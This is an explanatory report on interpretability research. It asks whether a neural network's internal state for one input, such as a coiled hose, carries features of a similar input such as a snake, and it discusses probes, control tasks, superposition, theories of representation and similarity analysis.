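# Testing whether a model's internal representation of one input carries features of similar inputs

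## The question and the background it needs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. It learns the settings for these calculations from examples during training. The calculations produce many intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers encode.

When a network receives a photograph of a coiled garden hose, its intermediate numbers presumably encode that the object is long, that it is coiled and that it is a hose. A coiled hose also looks rather like a snake, so the question is whether those numbers encode "snake" as well. *Features* are properties that a network may encode about an input, such as "coiled" or "snake". A researcher examines the numbers for the hose, the *test input*, and looks in them for features of the snake, the *resembling input*.

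Models confuse similar things, which is one reason to study their internal representations. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, on 258 photographs. For each photograph, one of the ten, Qwen3.5-Plus, picked an object that was there, such as a newspaper, and a similar object that was not, such as a magazine. When asked whether each object was in the picture, the models were right 97.36% of the time on average for the present object and 77.78% for the absent one. (The averages include a second run of five models in a mode that writes out reasoning before the answer.) Some of that gap may come from a bias towards answering "yes", which is correct only for the present object. A better comparison uses questions that assume an absent object is there, for instance by asking where in the picture it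 is. The models avoided accepting that false assumption in 72.76% of cases when the absent object was chosen at random, but in only 43.51% when it resembled something in the picture. Resemblance therefore lowered the success rate by about 29 points with the form of the question held fixed. These results don't show whether the model's internal representation of the newspaper already carries features of a magazine or the confusion starts later.

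The question also matters because interpretability methods often return a number for a feature, and that number is a reliable snake detector only if hoses do not raise it too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows false alarms from image models: a detector for "building" apparently responded to sky, and one for "car" to roads and buildings.

### Internal states

A network computes in *layers*. Each layer takes in the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones, called *activations*. The network processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and images as small patches. It keeps a separate list of activations for each token or patch, so each one has a position. The activations at layer *l* and position *t* form a vector, which Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, write as *h* with the subscripts *l* and *t*. An *internal state*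 is the vector, or set of vectors, that a network computes for an input at a given layer and position.

So "the internal state for the hose" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the layer and the position. Yoshida and colleagues examined vision-language models (VLMs) on simple diagrams of labelled shapes joined by arrows. The colour and shape of a node were readable mainly at the patches around that node, whereas the number of nodes was readable at nearly every patch in the later layers of the model's vision component, including patches of empty background. A snake feature might likewise be readable at the patches showing the hose, or at a patch of lawn.

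Researchers often average over patches because storing every patch's vector for thousands of images takes a lot of space. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, and they acknowledge that averaging discards the arrangement of the patches. The average can therefore lose properties that depend on that arrangement, such as which way a pedestrian is facing. Averaging would also dilute a feature present in only three of several hundred patches.

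### The parts of a vision-language model

Much of the evidence on similar inputs comes from vision-language models (VLMs). *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the three parts of a typical VLM. A *vision encoder* turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a *projector* maps these into the space that the language model uses for words, and the *language model* processes them together with the text to produce the answer. The projector is usually small. In InternVL3.5-2B, one of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues studied, it has 12.6 million parameters, compared with about 300 million in the encoder and about two billion in the language model.

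A researcher can run a test at any of the three, and a positive result means something different at each. In the usual design the vision encoder receives only the image, so a snake feature found there owes nothing to the wording of the question. At the projector's output the test shows whether the feature survives the passage into the language model's space. (The passage is not always a single step: Qwen3-VL-2B feeds the language model from four different depths of the encoder, through several projectors.)

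Image and text mix inside the language model, but the states at image positions can still be inspected. *LatentLens* (2026) describes an experiment that trained only the projector, left the other two parts unchanged, and then compared the states at image positions with stored states of words from captions. Most image positions were interpretable by this method at every layer examined.

But text that comes before the image can alter those same states. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on classifiers that used the states at an object's image positions to predict whether the prompt referred to that object. When the task was stated before the image, accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. When the prompt was empty or only described the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. So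 if a researcher puts "Is there a snake?" before the photograph and then finds "snake" at the hose's position, the question itself may have caused that result. The experiment tested which object the prompt referred to, not what kind of object it was, so in the snake case this is a risk to guard against rather than an established effect.

### Features as directions

No single number in a state comes labelled "snake". The usual working assumption is that a network encodes a feature as a direction in *activation space*, the space in which each state is a point. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a state as a sum:

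*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Here each *W* is a *feature direction* and each *x* is the strength with which that feature is present. In their familiar example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender is represented as a direction. The assumption that features are represented this way is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Only the last step has to be linear, and the computation that gets from pixels to a feature such as "coiled" can be arbitrarily complicated. Elhage and colleagues think the assumption plausible because linear operations make up most of a network's computation and can readily use features stored as directions.

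If states are sums of this kind, inputs with many features in common have states that lie close together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which form a cluster because they all score high on features such as furriness and pointy ears. A coiled hose and a coiled snake should also lie fairly close together because both are coiled, so their closeness alone is weak evidence that the representation of the hose contains a snake feature.

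In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples: several language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its internal states could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A failed search for "snake" might likewise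 mean that the network uses different categories from the ones we searched for.

The simplest way to get a number from a state and a direction is to take their *dot product*, which multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them, so doubling a state doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine similarity. A *reading* is the number that a test returns for one feature on one state.

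An example with invented numbers shows both at work. Suppose that states have only three coordinates and that the network encodes three features, along directions of length 1:

- coiled: (1, 0, 0)
- hose: (0, 1, 0)
- snake: (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The snake direction leans towards the coiled direction, as it might if most snakes in the training pictures were coiled. Let the hose photograph have 2 units of "coiled", 3 of "hose" and none of "snake". Its state is (2, 3, 0). A photograph of a snake has 2 units of "coiled" and 3 of "snake", which gives (3.8, 0, 2.4). The snake reading for the hose is then

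2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2.

The reading is positive even though the state contains no "snake", and it comes entirely from the coiling. In this small case, a different reading direction, (0, 0, 1.25), gives the exact amount of "snake" in each state.

| State (invented) | Dot product with the snake direction | Cosine with the snake direction | Dot product with (0, 0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
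| Hose (2, 3, 0) | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Snake (3.8, 0, 2.4) | 4.2 | 0.93 | 3 |

The direction that encodes a feature and the direction that best reads it can differ. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these are two kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as a list of numbers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost at right angles unless both vectors have lengths close to 1. In a real network, researchers have to estimate the directions from data. Under *superposition*, where a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, no set of reading directions can remove every overlap between features at once.

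The two whole states in the example are fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.47, but this number doesn't show which features make them similar. Cosines also depend on the coordinates. If we stretch the third axis of the example tenfold and the next layer undoes the stretch, the network computes the same thing, but the cosine between the hose state and the snake direction drops from 0.33 to 0.04. Yao and colleagues show that this kind of rescaling is possible at some places inside a language model. A cosine of 0.33 therefore means little by itself, and comparing inputs at the same layer of the same model is more informative.

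### Two neighbouring questions

A model can answer incorrectly even when its internal state encodes the relevant information. Theodoridis and colleagues used a driving simulator to make sets of street scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a feature from internal states, at every layer of several small VLMs. Sometimes the probe could distinguish the scenes but the model still answered incorrectly. They call this a cognitive failure, and use "perceptual failure" for cases where the information is not linearly readable in the model's states. Similarly, Yoshida and colleagues found that probes could recover the direction of an arrow from Qwen3-VL 8B's states, although the model gave the direction correctly 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

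A model's answer can also differ from what its internal state carries. The model may answer "a hose" while its state also carries "snake", or answer "a snake" because of something in the text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, when the five models that could reason in writing before answering did so, their average accuracy on questions that presupposed a lookalike fell from 60.93% to 40.16% on the same photographs. Errors that appear when a model writes more are hard to attribute to its vision encoder.

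Whether two different models represent things alike is a separate question. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations, even when one handles images and the other text. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* by comparing cosine similarities. If the hypothesis were true, two photographs that are close in a vision model should have captions about as close in a text model. In one of their examples, two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a similarity of only 0.44. In another, the captions have a similarity of 0.97 and the photographs −0.06. Over a large set of captioned photographs, the typical mismatch between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models.

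The hose question is about a single model, and the answer could be yes even if that model resembles no other. The result still matters in practice, because a snake direction taken from a text model isn't guaranteed to mean anything in a separate vision encoder.

The rest of this report first explains what it means for a state to carry a feature, and the different reasons a probe for "snake" might respond to a hose. It then covers the choice of comparison images, followed by superposition, which makes overlaps like the one in the worked example unavoidable. The methods that come next depend on these ideas. Some list the active features in a state, and others change the state to see whether the output changes accordingly. The report then describes experiments on lookalikes, on familiar objects with one property changed, and on inputs with several objects or words.

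## What it means for an internal state to carry a feature

The claim that the model's internal state for the hose carries a snake feature can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the feature is *readable*, meaning that an instrument applied to states at that layer can predict whether an input is a snake. A stronger claim is that the feature is *active* in the hose's state, meaning that the snake reading is higher for the hose than for *control inputs*, which match the hose except for its resemblance to a snake. The strongest is that the model *uses* the feature, so that removing it from the state would change what the model does next.

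Some invented scores show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a snake detector returns scores between 0 and 1, and gives 0.95 to photographs of snakes, 0.05 to the coiled hose and 0.05 to the same hose laid straight. "Snake" is then readable at this layer but not active in the coiled hose's state. If the coiled hose scored 0.30 instead, the feature would be active by this measure. The later layers might still not use whatever raised the score, in which case deleting it would not change any answer.

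Researchers who write about "representation" divide along similar lines. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the term across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and finds three conceptions. Some researchers count any state that carries information about a thing, some require the information to be relevant to a goal or in a usable format, and some require the state to affect what the system does. A rat's brain might carry easily decodable information about the texture of a maze's walls that plays no part in finding the food. A state that meets the third conception also doesn't necessarily meet the other two. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, drives the capture of prey, but they still debate what it represents and in what format. So even if we proved that a model uses some part of the hose's state, that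 wouldn't establish that this part encodes "snake".

The word "feature" adds to the confusion. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), interpretability researchers apply it to single neurons, directions and other internal units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends a helpful distinction from philosophy between the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, and its *content*, which is what it represents. A direction in activation space is a vehicle, and a researcher who has found one still has to show that it has a particular content, such as "snake".

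### How a probe works

The usual instrument for readability is a probe. To train one for "snake", a researcher collects photographs, labels each as snake or not, runs them through the network and records the state *h* at one layer. A linear probe turns each state into a probability:

p(snake | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a direction, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the network, to reduce the average *cross-entropy loss*, which for each photograph is −log of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The researcher then tests the probe on photographs it has not seen, and if it does well, "snake" is readable at that layer.

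Readability is therefore a property of a collection of states. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a single state carries no information in the statistical sense, because information requires variation. A state is informative only relative to some way of decoding the collection it comes from. Asking what the hose's state contains means asking what a particular probe returns for it, which depends heavily on the photographs used to train the probe.

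In the invented network of the previous section, the hose's state was (2, 3, 0) and the snake's was (3.8, 0, 2.4). Suppose an empty lawn's state is (0, 0, 0). A probe trained only on snakes and lawns can use the first coordinate alone, answering "snake" whenever it exceeds 1. This probe makes no mistakes on its test photographs, but it classifies the hose as a snake. If the researcher adds hoses to the training set, labelled "not snake", a probe can instead subtract the second coordinate from the first. This gives 3.8 for the snake, −1 for the hose and 0 for the lawn, so a threshold of 1 again classifies all three correctly. But if we add one unit of "snake" to the hose, its state becomes (2.6, 3, 0.8), and the second probe gives −0.4 and misses the added feature. Neither probe uses the third coordinate, the only one that "snake" alone contributes to. A probe can therefore be highly accurate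 on snakes and still give a false alarm on the hose or miss "snake" when the hose's state does contain it.

### Control tasks

Early worries about probes concerned a different failure. A large probe with many training examples can learn a task by itself, whatever the states encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure this by training the same kind of probe on a task with meaningless labels. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 categories, using the internal states of the language model ELMo. For the *control task* they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at that only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

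selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but also scored 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on parts of speech almost unchanged at 97.2%. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

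Random labels are not always a reliable baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a language model through a prompt. This method reached 74.48% on a control task of the same kind, less than 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it was selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since the model's own representations may also help.

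For the hose, selectivity has a more basic limit. Control tasks show whether a probe depends on memorisation, but not which property it reads from the states. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. If a "snake" probe in fact detects coiling, and most snakes in the test photographs are coiled while most other things are not, the probe will do well on the real task. It will do badly when every type of object gets a random label, because coiling doesn't predict random labels. Its selectivity will be high even though it detects coiling.

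### Why a strong probe can read anything

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more radical objection. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the state is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss is never below it, so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the state holds about the label. In a hypothetical case where half the photographs show snakes, H(T) is 1 bit, and a probe loss of 0.3 bits means that the states hold at least 0.7 bits about "snake". A better probe has a lower loss,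 which gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the best probe available, however complex, and that it is a false choice to ask whether the state encodes the property or the probe "just learned the task".

Processing an input can lose information about it but can't add any. If no two sentences produce the same states, the states determine the sentence, and a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the sentence and work out the label. The states then contain exactly as much information about the label as the input did. Likewise, if different photographs produce different states at every layer, such a probe could read "snake" at every layer, along with any other property that someone could work out from the pixels. The claim that a feature is readable is therefore almost uninformative unless the probe is limited.

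In practice, Pimentel and colleagues compared states from the language model BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. On parts of speech, BERT's states gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five of eleven languages. On a harder grammatical task, their advantage was at most about 12%. Some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues attributed these to the difficulty of training probes on finite data. They ended by asking for a rigorous account of *ease of extraction*.

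*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the states, so properties that are harder to extract get longer codes. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the information that a specified family of probes can use beyond what it gets from a baseline. By both measures, how readable a feature is depends on what kind of reader is used. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. A linear probe is a sensible choice if the network's own later layers read features roughly linearly, but the probe's accuracy doesn't test that assumption.

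### Use and error

Under Harding's three criteria, a set of states represents a property if it carries information about the property (*information*), if the system uses that information to perform its task (*use*), and if a state could in principle represent the property incorrectly (*misrepresentation*). A successful probe is enough to show that the information criterion is met, but testing the other two requires changing the state.

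To test whether a system uses a property, Harding asks the experimenter to alter a state so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties return the same results as before. The system's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a higher probability than "are". If removing grammatical number makes the two about equally likely, that is evidence of use. If the model switches to "was" instead, something other than number has changed. The test for misrepresentation pushes the probes towards the true label and checks whether the output improves. Her example is a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. In that case, pushing the state towards "noun"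 should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

The hose example requires both tests, on different photographs. Removing "snake" should make the model's answers worse on pictures of snakes, and pushing the state towards "not a snake" should improve its answers on pictures of hoses that it gets wrong. If the model already names a hose correctly, there is no error to repair, so a weak snake feature would show up only if the measure of performance registers small shifts in probability.

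Not everyone thinks the third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its purposes. The criterion matters for the hose because "the model represents the hose as a snake" describes an error, and a theory that doesn't allow for error can't express that.

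In an earlier attempt at exact criteria, *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for concepts into four pass-or-fail tests and applied them to five image models. Their synthetic pictures fell into 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. One class, "dax", consisted of smooth ovals in a horizontal row. The four tests checked whether a classifier's labels followed the intended visual properties, whether a probe for one property worked on combinations of properties it had not been trained on, whether one property could be removed from an internal state without damaging the others, and whether removing it affected the classifier accordingly.

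The models largely passed the first three tests and all failed the last. When Lovering and Pavlick removed layout, for example, a probe could no longer read it, but the classifier still named the class correctly far more often than chance. The layout had been readable, but the classifier was apparently relying on some other part of the state. They treat this result cautiously because their method erases one linear direction at a time, and when they erased more directions, performance fell for every property at once. The fault may therefore lie with the method rather than the models. Harding requires the removal to work against every plausible probe, which addresses this weakness, though an experimenter can only check a sample of probes.

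Closeness between states might also carry a feature, but again only if the network uses it. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that relations between states represent relations between things only where the network has an operation that exploits them. Attention, the mechanism by which such models relate one position to another, takes dot products between vectors derived from the states, but only for positions within a single input. When a picture shows a hose alone, attention never compares the hose's state with that of a snake in another photograph, so it can't use the similarity a researcher measures between the two pictures.

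### "Snake", or "snake or coiled hose"?

Suppose that coiled hoses reliably activate the same direction in a model that snakes do. One could conclude that the model represents the hose as a snake, but one could equally conclude that the direction has always meant "snake or coiled hose" and the model has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. It arose for theories that explain what a mental state means by what causes it or what it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that a snake is present only if a snake is present. If meaning were just information in this sense, no state could ever be wrong.

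Baker and colleagues discuss a similar case, the electrical outlets that people see as faces. If a brain area were to respond to outlets exactly as it does to faces, its activity, considered only as information, would stand for "face or outlet". More measurements of the same kind don't help decide between the two interpretations, since both predict the same readings for snakes and hoses. Each of the main replies relies on a further fact, so each calls for a different test.

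Dretske replied that a state acquires its meaning during a period of learning, when it is tied to the right cause, and can misfire afterwards. For a neural network, that would mean examining the training data. If the photographs that shaped the direction were of snakes, and hoses came with captions about hoses, there is some reason to call the direction's response to a hose an error. Fodor objected that a lookalike would also have triggered the state during learning, had one turned up. Dretske's account is also harder to apply to large models, because they go through several phases of training with different aims and it's unclear which one should count as the learning period.

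Fodor proposed *asymmetric dependence* in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On this account, if a state means "snake", hoses trigger it only because snakes do, and not the reverse. This suggests an experiment that is hard to do on a brain but feasible on a network. One could train one copy of the model until snakes no longer activate the direction and check whether hoses still do, then train another copy until hoses no longer activate it and check whether snakes still do. If the direction means "snake", neither input should activate it in the first copy, and only snakes should activate it in the second. If it means "coiled", the dependence should not be asymmetric. However, retraining may alter much else besides the intended link.

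*Teleosemantic* theories, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed, hold that a state means what it has the function of indicating, and that the process that selected the state determines this function. Training is a kind of selection process, so the test would be to find out which predictions the direction helped with during training. A hose that activates the direction is a false alarm if training selected the direction because it helped predict the word "snake" in captions, but not if it mostly helped with winding outlines of all sorts.

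On other theories, what a state represents depends on its effects. According to Baker and colleagues, a researcher explaining an actual error should look for the internal state whose downstream effect would have been appropriate if the thing had been there. The state produced by a hose misrepresents the hose as a snake if it makes the model behave as though a snake were present, for instance by warning the user to step back. This is the easiest of the replies to test, since a researcher only has to change the state and look at the output. It is also the strictest, because a snake feature with no effect on the output would not count.

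A related puzzle is whether the direction stands for something out in the world, namely snakes, or for the winding, tube-shaped patch of pixels that snakes produce. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving both puzzles at once "the hard problem", and they examine 248 probabilistic theories of content with that problem in mind. A partial check is to test the direction on images of snakes that lack the outline, such as a head poking out of a hole. If the direction responds to those, it detects more than the outline.

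A model that processes a hose might have a "snake" feature active without mistaking the hose for a snake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describe a similar case, in which someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog without falsely believing that a dog is there.

### The argument, and its second premise

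The case for saying that the hose's state carries "snake", in the sense of active, has three premises:

1. The snake reading is higher for the hose than for control inputs.
2. The instrument measures "snake" and not something correlated with it.
3. Nothing else in the state produces the reading.

If all three premises are true, something in the state raises the reading, and "snake" is the only remaining explanation. Showing that the model uses the feature would require an intervention. Premise 1 depends on the choice of controls, premise 2 on how the researcher built the instrument, and premise 3 on how much the feature directions overlap inside the network.

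In a hypothetical training set of 500 photographs of snakes and 500 of other things, 450 of the snakes are coiled but only 50 of the other things are. A probe that detects only coiling would classify 90% of these photographs correctly, but it would get only 50% on a test set with equal numbers of coiled snakes, uncoiled snakes, coiled other things and uncoiled other things. Testing on photographs without the correlation between snakes and coiling is therefore the most direct check of premise 2. A snake probe that still scores near 90% on the balanced set is detecting something other than coiling.

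Lovering and Pavlick ran a check of this kind with colour. They trained linear classifiers on the states of image models using pictures in which each class had its own colour 99% of the time, then tested them on pictures in which only the intended properties distinguished the classes. Accuracy was about 98% when colour gave no clue to the class during training. With the 99% correlation, it fell to about 75% for the pretrained models, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so the classifiers had learned partly colour and partly the intended properties. They also found that probes trained on a property in many combinations carried over to new combinations better than probes trained on it in one. A snake probe should therefore learn from snakes in many postures and places, and its negative examples should include coiled ropes and cables.

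Where balancing isn't possible, a researcher can build the correlate into the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes reported for the main layers beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they were detecting more than position. For the hose, a researcher could shuffle the labels "snake" and "not snake" separately among coiled and uncoiled objects.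 A probe that detected only coils would do no better than one trained on those shuffled labels.

The information measure gives the same kind of result in bits. In the invented training set, knowing only whether an object is coiled reduces the uncertainty about "snake" from 1 bit to 0.47, so coiling alone could account for 0.53 bits. If a probe on the states has a loss of 0.3 bits on photographs with the same proportions, the states carry at least 0.7 bits of information about "snake", and at least 0.17 of those bits go beyond coiling.

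Each of these checks deals with a correlate that someone thought to name, and there could always be more, such as scales, grass, a forked shape, or the photographic style of wildlife pictures. Harding recommends testing many properties, since probes take little compute, but concedes that some of the relevant ones may not match any human concept. She also allows that when even intervention can't separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which of them the states represent. A probe can also pass every check over thousands of photographs and still respond to hoses for the wrong reason, if the training set had nothing like a hose in it. The most relevant evidence for premise 2 comes from inputs close to the hose that share its suspicious properties but don't look like snakes, such as a coil of flat ribbon. If they score as high as the hose, the premise is doubtful.

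### Five explanations of a positive reading

A snake reading that is higher for the hose than for controls has at least five possible explanations, and only two of them are consistent with the conclusion.

| Explanation | What produces the reading | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | The hose really is coiled, and the instrument responds to coiling | Premise 2 fails |
| Competing interpretation | The model treats "snake" as a possible interpretation of the picture | Conclusion holds |
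| Associated knowledge | The hose calls up what the model has learned about snakes | Conclusion holds |
| Interference | Other active features have directions that overlap with the snake direction | Premise 3 fails |
| Artefact of the instrument | The probe memorised its examples, or responds to something incidental such as the background | Premise 2 fails |

A shared feature and interference are easy to confuse because coiling can cause both. With a shared feature, the problem is in the probe, which could fit its training photographs without distinguishing snakes from coils. Better photographs would fix this. With interference, the probe may have found the exact direction along which the network encodes "snake", but that direction points partly the same way as the one for "coiled", as it did in the invented network. Training the probe on more photographs of snakes won't change the directions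 the network uses.

A competing interpretation and associated knowledge both involve a snake feature that is really present, but only a competing interpretation implies that the model is somewhat uncertain about what it is seeing. In that case, the reading should be higher in blurred or distant photographs and fall when details such as a brass nozzle and a tap make the hose easy to identify. If the feature reflects associated knowledge, the reading should persist even when the picture is clear. The words "garden hose" in a sentence might even raise the snake feature inside the language model without a picture.

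More than one of these explanations can apply to the same photograph. If a reading were 0.30, for example, coiling might account for 0.20 and real doubt about the object for the other 0.10. Showing that one explanation holds doesn't rule out the others, so researchers need a separate comparison for each.

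## Similar inputs, minimal pairs and controls

A hose can resemble a snake in more than one way, so researchers have to decide which resemblance their control inputs should remove.

Two things resemble each other *in appearance* when they share outlines, colours or textures, as a coiled green hose and a coiled green snake do. They resemble each other *in meaning* when they are related kinds of thing, even if they look different. For example, a cobra and a tortoise are both reptiles, and a hose and a watering can both water plants. Two inputs are similar *in the model's own space* when the model computes nearby internal states for them. The hose and the snake have hardly any meaning in common, so whether they are close in the model's space as well as in appearance has to be measured, and any closeness may have several causes.

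*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) used three measures to check pairs of images that look alike but have different correct answers. SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, averaged 0.86, where 1 means identical. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, averaged 0.14, where 0 means identical. To measure similarity in meaning, the paper used CLIP, a model trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. The cosine similarity between the two images' CLIP vectors averaged 0.95. However, a CLIP score is itself a similarity between one model's representations, and here it was high for images that differed in the detail that decided the answer. For the hose and the snake, human judgements of similarity would be a safer guide to meaning.

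Inputs that look alike can have similar representations in a model. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested CLIP on finding images of coloured shapes that matched a text. With colour held fixed, the errors were concentrated on shapes that look alike, especially pentagons and hexagons. The size of this effect probably depends on the layer. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that CLIP's earlier layers mainly encode colours and simple patterns, its middle layers objects, and its later layers whole scenes. An image of a hose on a lawn and one of a snake on a lawn might therefore be close in an early layer because both contain a winding band, further apart in a middle layer because the objects differ, and close again in a late layer because both scenes are lawns.

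### Comparing whole states

The simplest measure of closeness in the model's space is the cosine similarity between two whole states. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, applied this and other distance measures to the layer just before the classification in two image classifiers. In both, cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. They also compared sentences in two language models by dividing the average distance between two topics by the average distance within a topic. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio based on cosines was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT-large. For tweets with and without hate speech, the ratio was 1.01 in both models.

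A ratio of 1.01 doesn't show that the models fail to encode hatefulness. The cosine depends on every direction in the state, so a feature that separates two groups well along a single direction may barely affect it. They also averaged the activation patterns of sleeping cats and found that new pictures of standing cats departed from that average about as much as new pictures of sleeping cats did. A similar comparison of coiled and straight hoses might also show no difference, even if a probe could tell them apart.

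Even a high cosine doesn't show which features two inputs share. In the invented network used earlier, the dot product of the hose's state (2, 3, 0) and the snake's state (3.8, 0, 2.4) is 7.6, which we can split into its sources:

- 2 × 2 = 4 comes from the 2 units of "coiled" in each picture.
- 2 × 3 × 0.6 = 3.6 comes from the hose's 2 units of "coiled" and the snake's 3 units of "snake", because the two directions overlap.

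So almost half of the similarity comes from features that the two pictures don't share. Suppose a second hose has 0.8 units of "coiled", the same 3 of "hose", and 1 of "snake". Its state is (1.4, 3, 0.8), and its cosine with the snake photograph is 0.47, the same as the first hose's. We therefore can't tell from the cosine whether a hose's state contains "snake".

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) uses many inputs instead of two. The researcher runs them through the network and makes a table of the similarity between the states of every pair. The researcher then makes a second table for the same inputs from another source, such as a second network, human judgements or a hypothesis about what matters. The RSA score is the correlation between corresponding entries of the two tables, with each pair counted once.

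In the invented network, we can add a straight hose with state (0, 3, 0) and a straight snake with state (1.8, 0, 2.4) to the coiled hose and the coiled snake. We can then check whether the cosines between the states fit better with similarity depending on the kind of object or on posture.

| Pair (invented) | Cosine | Same kind of object | Same posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coiled hose, straight hose | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
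| Coiled snake, straight snake | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| Coiled hose, coiled snake | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight hose, straight snake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coiled hose, straight snake | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight hose, coiled snake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosines correlate at 0.88 with the object hypothesis and at −0.38 with the posture hypothesis. But the network encodes posture, since we gave both coiled pictures 2 units of "coiled". The posture hypothesis scores low because the pairs that share a posture contain different objects, and the object features are stronger. An RSA score measures how well two overall patterns of similarity match, and a feature can be present in the network without affecting its overall pattern much.

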